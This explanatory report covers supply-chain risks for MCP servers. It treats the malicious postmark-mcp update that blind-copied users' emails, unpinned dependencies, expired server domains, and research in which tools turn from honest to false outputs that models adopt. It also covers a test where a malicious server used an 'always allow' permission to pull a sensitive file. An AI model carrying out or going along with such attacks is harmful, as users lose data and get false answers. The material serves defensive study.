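| Tool definition | Only if the publisher signs the definition itself | Not in the official registry, whose records leave out tool definitions | Usually for local servers, not for remote ones |
| The server's own package | Yes if an outsider without the key made the change, no if the publisher did | Only as a new version number, if the publisher updates the record | Yes, the client keeps the old version |
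| Packages it depends on | Not if they download separately | No | Only if the pin covers every dependency |
| Code behind a remote address | No | No | No |
| Owner of a domain or account | Yes, if the client remembers the old key and the new owner lacks it | Not reliably, since the new owner can pass the name check | It keeps the old code of a local server but does nothing for a remote one |

Pinning prevents a change, whereas the other two detect one. But pinning keeps only the code the same. A local server can still change while the pinned file stays identical, if it has a delayed change built in or fetches new instructions from the internet.

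Clients can miss changes even on the user's own machine. *TrustShiftProbe* (Rostamzadeh, Narula and colleagues, 2026) cites MCPoison, a 2025 flaw in which agents in code editors kept trusting an approved configuration after someone had changed what it ran.

Most servers' public records change slowly. *Registry Descriptions Go Stale Unevenly* (Bharti, 2026) followed 19,099 servers in the official registry for 89 days. Within 30 days, 11.9% of the records changed, and 3.3% had a change to the description, a summary of at most 100 characters. About three-quarters of the servers never changed their record, while the most active 5% produced 61% of the changes. A user with ten typical servers would see about one changed record a month, though the code behind those records may change much more often.

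### The postmark-mcp case

Postmark, a service that companies use to send email, maintains an official MCP server on GitHub. In September 2025, an independent developer copied that server's code and published it on npm as "postmark-mcp". According to the security company Koi, the developer used a real name and had a GitHub profile full of legitimate projects.

Versions 1.0.0 to 1.0.15 worked as described and did nothing else. Version 1.0.16 added one line of code that sent a blind copy of every email to an address the developer controlled. Those emails could include password resets, invoices and internal memos.

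Koi's scanning software flagged the new version because its behaviour had changed, and the company's researchers then read the code. The developer did not reply when they made contact, but deleted the package from npm. Koi published its findings on 25 September, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Malicious AI Agent Server Reportedly Steals Emails*. OSV's public record of the malicious package, *MAL-2025-47604* (2025), followed the next day and also dates the harmful behaviour from version 1.0.16. Deleting the package from npm did not remove it from computers that already had it, so those copies could keep forwarding mail.

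Nobody knows how many people the server exposed. Koi started from 1,500 downloads a week, guessed that 20% were in active use, and estimated that about 300 organisations were sending a total of 3,000 to 15,000 emails a day. Downloads are a poor count of users because one machine can download a package many times.

ThaiCERT's *Researchers Discover First Malicious MCP Server in Rogue Postmark-MCP Package* (2025) reports that the developer uploaded the package on 15 September and released version 1.0.16 on 17 September. If those dates are right, the package had a clean record for only two days, which makes Koi's account of a trusted tool that turned on its users doubtful. The earlier versions look more like preparation than an honest project. A long list of past releases would also be poor evidence of good conduct unless the client checks how much time they cover.

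Most trust signals would have looked fine when the harmful version appeared. The user had chosen to install the server. If the developer had signed both versions, both signatures would have been valid. A client that compared tool definitions would have found no difference, because only the code had changed. An approval prompt would have shown the recipients the model chose, but not the one the server added afterwards. Limits on the server's network access would probably have failed too, because the server sent the copies as part of ordinary emails.

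Evidence of origin could have helped earlier. The developer could have verified a name based on a personal GitHub account, but not one based on Postmark's domain. A build attestation would have pointed to the developer's repository instead of Postmark's, so a client that knew the official repository could have rejected the package from its first version. However, many honest people publish servers for products they do not own, so the mismatch would have shown that the server was not Postmark's, but not that it was malicious.

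Pinning version 1.0.15 protected users from the change, but anyone who first installed the server after 17 September and pinned it then would have kept the harmful version.

### Pinned servers with unpinned dependencies

Pinning a server's version does not necessarily pin the packages it depends on. Zorz (2026), in *Your pinned MCP server may not be as pinned as you think*, reports tests by James Lagermann of Corelight, a network-security company. One server on an administrator's workstation, set to run a fixed release, ran with 15 different sets of dependencies over five weeks, although nobody had changed its configuration. Of its 69 packages, 23 changed version, including the MCP software kit, the cryptography library and one that handles login tokens.

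The cause was the launcher, a program that downloads a Python package and runs it. The server's developers had supplied a lock file, which lists the exact version and hash of every dependency. The launcher did not use this file. It used a looser list of requirements, so each time it rebuilt the server's environment, it fetched the versions current at the time. Another server started 162 times in one week. Most starts reused an existing environment, but the workstation held 19 separate builds of the same release.

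Frequent rebuilding matters because attackers who hijack a popular package may control it for only minutes or hours before somebody notices. A machine that rebuilds every couple of days has many more chances to download the bad version than one that installs once. The servers on this workstation also had valuable access, making more than 1,600 connections in a week to 11 management systems, including the company's firewall.

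Lagermann then reviewed 35 servers from two vendors' catalogues and Corelight's own lab. For 23 of them, the recommended installation fetched dependencies from a public package registry, either at every launch or whenever somebody installed the server or built its image. The sample was not random, so the two-thirds figure may not hold for servers in general, but the review shows that users can follow the official instructions and still get code that nobody reviewed.

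Attackers have already compromised packages that many servers rely on. Stacklok's *Examining the impact of npm supply chain attacks on MCP* describes malicious releases of 18 packages, including the widely used "debug" and "chalk". They were indirect dependencies of the protocol's official TypeScript kit, so a server could have included them without its publisher knowing.

Corelight also tested freezing servers as a remedy. The team pinned five servers to an exact source revision, installed each one once from a lock file with hashes, turned off update checks and started the installed copy directly. The servers started 457 times over the next two weeks, and each one's package list always matched the list from the day of installation. But freezing also keeps outdated packages in place. When the team froze one server, 40 of its packages were already older than the versions the launcher would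 have fetched that day, and some of those affected security.

A pin also depends on its identifier continuing to refer to the same code. Heaton (2026), in *Tags move, so lock what your build pipeline runs*, explains that a project's owner can move a GitHub version label such as "v4" to different code. In March 2025, an attacker took over a popular tool for automated builds and moved all its version labels to a malicious revision, which then ran in projects whose own files had not changed. In October 2026, GitHub made lock files generally available for automated builds. A lock file records the exact revision behind each label, and GitHub runs that revision even if the label moves.

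The client then has to check that it received the code it asked for. Constantin (2026) reports in *Plugin4Shell* that Claude Code, Codex, GitHub Copilot and Gemini CLI all failed to do this properly for pinned plugins. By late September, Anthropic and OpenAI had fixed the flaw, but Microsoft had not. Google did not plan to fix it because it was retiring Gemini CLI.

### Remote servers and abandoned domains

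Users cannot keep a remote server at a fixed version, because its operator can change the code at any time. The operator can also go out of business, leaving the server's address for anyone to take over.

OX Security, which sells security products, looked for such cases and reported the results in *Welcome to the Jungle* (2026), an article it contributed to The Hacker News. It collected 15,465 server listings, which contained 5,095 different hostnames (the part of a web address that identifies the machine). About 2.3% of the hostnames, or roughly 117, no longer led anywhere. Six were on expired domains that anyone could register for $4 to $12 a year. The article gives the number of registries as five, but Muncaster (2026), in *MCP Is Creating Major Governance Gaps, Researchers Warn*, names three, so it is unclear exactly which registries the survey covers.

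Six domains out of 5,095 is a small number, and OX Security does not report any misuse of them, but the possible harm to each remaining user is serious. A client that still has the old address in its settings would send its requests to the new owner, and those requests can contain the user's data and login tokens. The new owner could also pass the official registry's domain check, so the client would probably notice the change only if it had recorded the old operator's key and required it.

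### Checking whether a server still behaves the same way

A client can still watch what a server does even if nobody can inspect its code. The protocol's security interest group lists as an open problem that servers may change their behaviour while in use, and two research systems from 2026 try to detect such changes.

Rostamzadeh and colleagues studied servers that return accurate answers for the first several calls and then return false ones. The tool definitions never change, so scanners that read them don't detect the attack. In one kind of attack, the server returns real data about the wrong company. In another, it reverses an answer, such as from "in stock" to "out of stock". The researchers ran 360 test cases on six models, including GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.8, and counted an attack as successful if the model's final answer adopted the false information.

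On average, 69.5% of the attacks succeeded. Attacks that corrupted information succeeded far more often than those that tried to make the model reveal secrets, which the models mostly refused. The researchers attribute the high rate to trust built up during the honest period. That is plausible, but a model that asks a tool for a share price has little reason to doubt even the first answer. Because these success rates all come from servers that started honestly, they do not show on their own how much the honest period contributed.

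Their defence, called SHIELD, learns what normal responses look like during the honest period. It then checks later responses for missing fields, unusual numbers and implausible content, and blocks those that seem wrong. SHIELD reduced the attack success rate to 42.7%. It worked best when the attack left a visible trace. When the server returned genuine data about the wrong subject, attacks still succeeded 74% of the time, down from 90.6%.

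SHIELD wrongly flagged 7.7% of honest responses, and its overall accuracy was 66.2%. Rostamzadeh and colleagues describe the false-alarm rate as low, but agents make many calls. If the errors were independent, a session with 15 honest calls would have about a 70% chance of at least one false alarm:

1 − (1 − 0.077)^15 ≈ 0.70

If each alarm interrupted the user, SHIELD would bring back the problem of too many prompts.

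The other system, *ProbeID* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), sends its own test inputs to a tool instead of waiting for the user's requests. It records the tool's responses to up to 512 inputs when the user or administrator first accepts the tool. Later, it resends a secret random selection of those inputs and compares the answers, ignoring details such as timestamps that normally vary. If the answers differ too much, it blocks the tool.

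The researchers replaced eight tools with altered versions to test the check. With eight inputs per check, it missed the replacement 15.4% of the time. With 32 inputs it missed 0.6%, and with 64 it missed none. It never refused an unchanged tool. But for two other tools, none of the recorded inputs triggered the altered behaviour, so the replacements passed every time.

If a change affects a share s of possible inputs, the probability that m random tests all miss it is (1 − s)^m. With 32 tests, that probability is about 19% for a change that affects one input in 20, and more than 99% for a change that affects one in 10,000. Random testing is therefore unlikely to catch a publisher who wants to harm one particular customer.

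The researchers also tried ProbeID with a working agent on 16 tasks. Altered tools fed false values into 15 tasks without ProbeID and nine with it. The agent got a perfect score on the benchmark's ordinary measure of success in both cases, which suggests that a user might not notice the false values.

Neither system would have caught postmark-mcp, because the server returned its usual confirmation that the email had been sent, with no trace of the theft. Testing a mail tool with ProbeID also means sending mail, so the tests need an isolated copy of the account.

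ProbeID gives better evidence about ordinary change. The researchers sent the same requests repeatedly to 59 tools from 16 real servers over 11 weeks, with every version pinned, and the responses of seven tools changed. Three were weather tools with new content. Another three changed after a reinstallation brought in a different version of a dependency, much as Corelight found. None of the seven changes appeared malicious, so a client that treated every change in behaviour as an attack would have raised seven false alarms.

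### Asking again, updating silently or freezing

A client has three basic ways to deal with a new version, and each has a serious drawback.

One option is to ask the user for approval again whenever a server changes. Corelight's server changed its dependencies 14 times in five weeks, so a user with ten such servers would get about 28 requests a week. Almost all would concern harmless updates to packages the user had never heard of, and few users could identify a harmful one.

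A server can update silently. Version 1.0.16 of postmark-mcp would have reached anyone whose client always fetched the latest release this way. The same problem affects permissions. Muncaster describes a test in which OX Security's malicious server first asked Claude Code for a harmless file, and the user chose "always allow". The server then obtained a sensitive file without another prompt. Anthropic replied that this was the documented behaviour of that setting. The test used an old model, Claude Haiku 3.5, but the setting would have the same effect with a newer one unless the model refused.

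The alternative is to pin the server to the approved version, which also keeps any flaw that the publisher fixes later. Zorz (2026), in *AI coding agents are installing MCP servers that will never be patched*, reports that researchers at Glow Labs found four serious flaws in old reference servers that their maintainers had archived in May 2025. The worst can let an attacker run any command on the user's machine, and no fix is coming. Glow Labs has counted more than 17.3 million downloads of deprecated packages since July 2025. These downloads happen partly because coding agents learned the old names from their training data. Nobody has yet reported an attack that uses these flaws, but pinning one of these servers would leave its flaws in place.

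### Rules for renewed approval

Several compromises try to avoid the worst of these outcomes. The table applies each to the harmful release of postmark-mcp.

| Rule | Would it have stopped version 1.0.16? | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Ask the user after any change in the code | Only if the user refused what looked like a routine update | Many prompts |
| Ask only when a tool definition changes | No, because only the code changed | Misses changes in behaviour |
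| Have an expert review each update before moving the pin | Probably, because the reviewer would have seen the added line | Experts' time |
| Wait 14 days before using a new release | Yes, because the developer had deleted the package by then | Delays security fixes |
| Compare responses with earlier ones | No, because the responses looked the same | False alarms and extra calls |

Expert review is the most direct answer. The security firm Bishop Fox recommends that organisations review community packages before adopting them, pin them internally, and review them again before moving the pin. Docker's nightly reviews apply much the same idea to a public catalogue. Expert review suits a company with security staff, or a user who relies on a catalogue that reviews its servers, but reviewers have to check dependencies as well as the server's own code.

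A waiting period takes much less work. *We pinned every AI skill we run to a hash* (Alfred and Bob, 2026) describes how the small firm Workloft applies one to 60 add-ons for its agents, including a local MCP server and its Python packages. A daily scan, which takes about six seconds, compares each file's hash with the recorded one and reports any difference. Staff cannot approve a changed add-on for 14 days unless they give a written reason. The scan handled all ten of the firm's own test cases correctly, which shows that it can detect changed files. Judging those changes is harder, because a hash cannot distinguish a security fix from a change that enables theft.

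Waiting helps only if somebody examines new releases in the meantime. For postmark-mcp, Koi's scanner did so within about eight days. An obscure server might go unexamined for 14 days or even a year. The delay also gives attackers two more weeks to exploit a flaw that the new version fixes. A sensible exception would let urgent fixes through early, but only when an independent vulnerability record confirms the flaw, because an attacker can describe any release as urgent.

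Registry operators also have to choose what to recheck. Bharti found that rechecking the 5% of servers with the most past changes would catch only about 20% of the known servers whose descriptions changed next, and none of the new arrivals. Bharti instead recommends rechecking a description as soon as its hash changes and periodically rechecking the whole catalogue. The measurements cover only registry descriptions, but the same method would work for tool definitions and packages, which the operator can also hash.

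Clients could prompt users only about changes they can judge. OWASP's *MCP04:2025* (2025), guidance from a non-profit security organisation, lists warning signs including changed hashes, new dependencies, altered tool definitions and contact with unknown domains. These call for different responses. If a calendar server adds a tool that sends mail, or starts labelling a deletion tool as read-only, the user or administrator can understand the change and should decide on it. If the server updates a cryptography library, a waiting period or an expert review is more useful than a prompt.

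For either kind of change, the client should tie its trust to the exact code and definitions that somebody approved, not to the server's name. If the client stopped asking for approval before calls because the server had a good record, it should start asking again when the code changes, at least for calls that could do serious damage, because that record belongs to the old version.

With a remote server, the client can compare only the definitions and responses, so it needs other limits. It can let approvals expire and give the server narrow, short-lived credentials. It can also remove servers that the user has not called for several months, so that it stops sending requests to an abandoned address before somebody else buys the domain.
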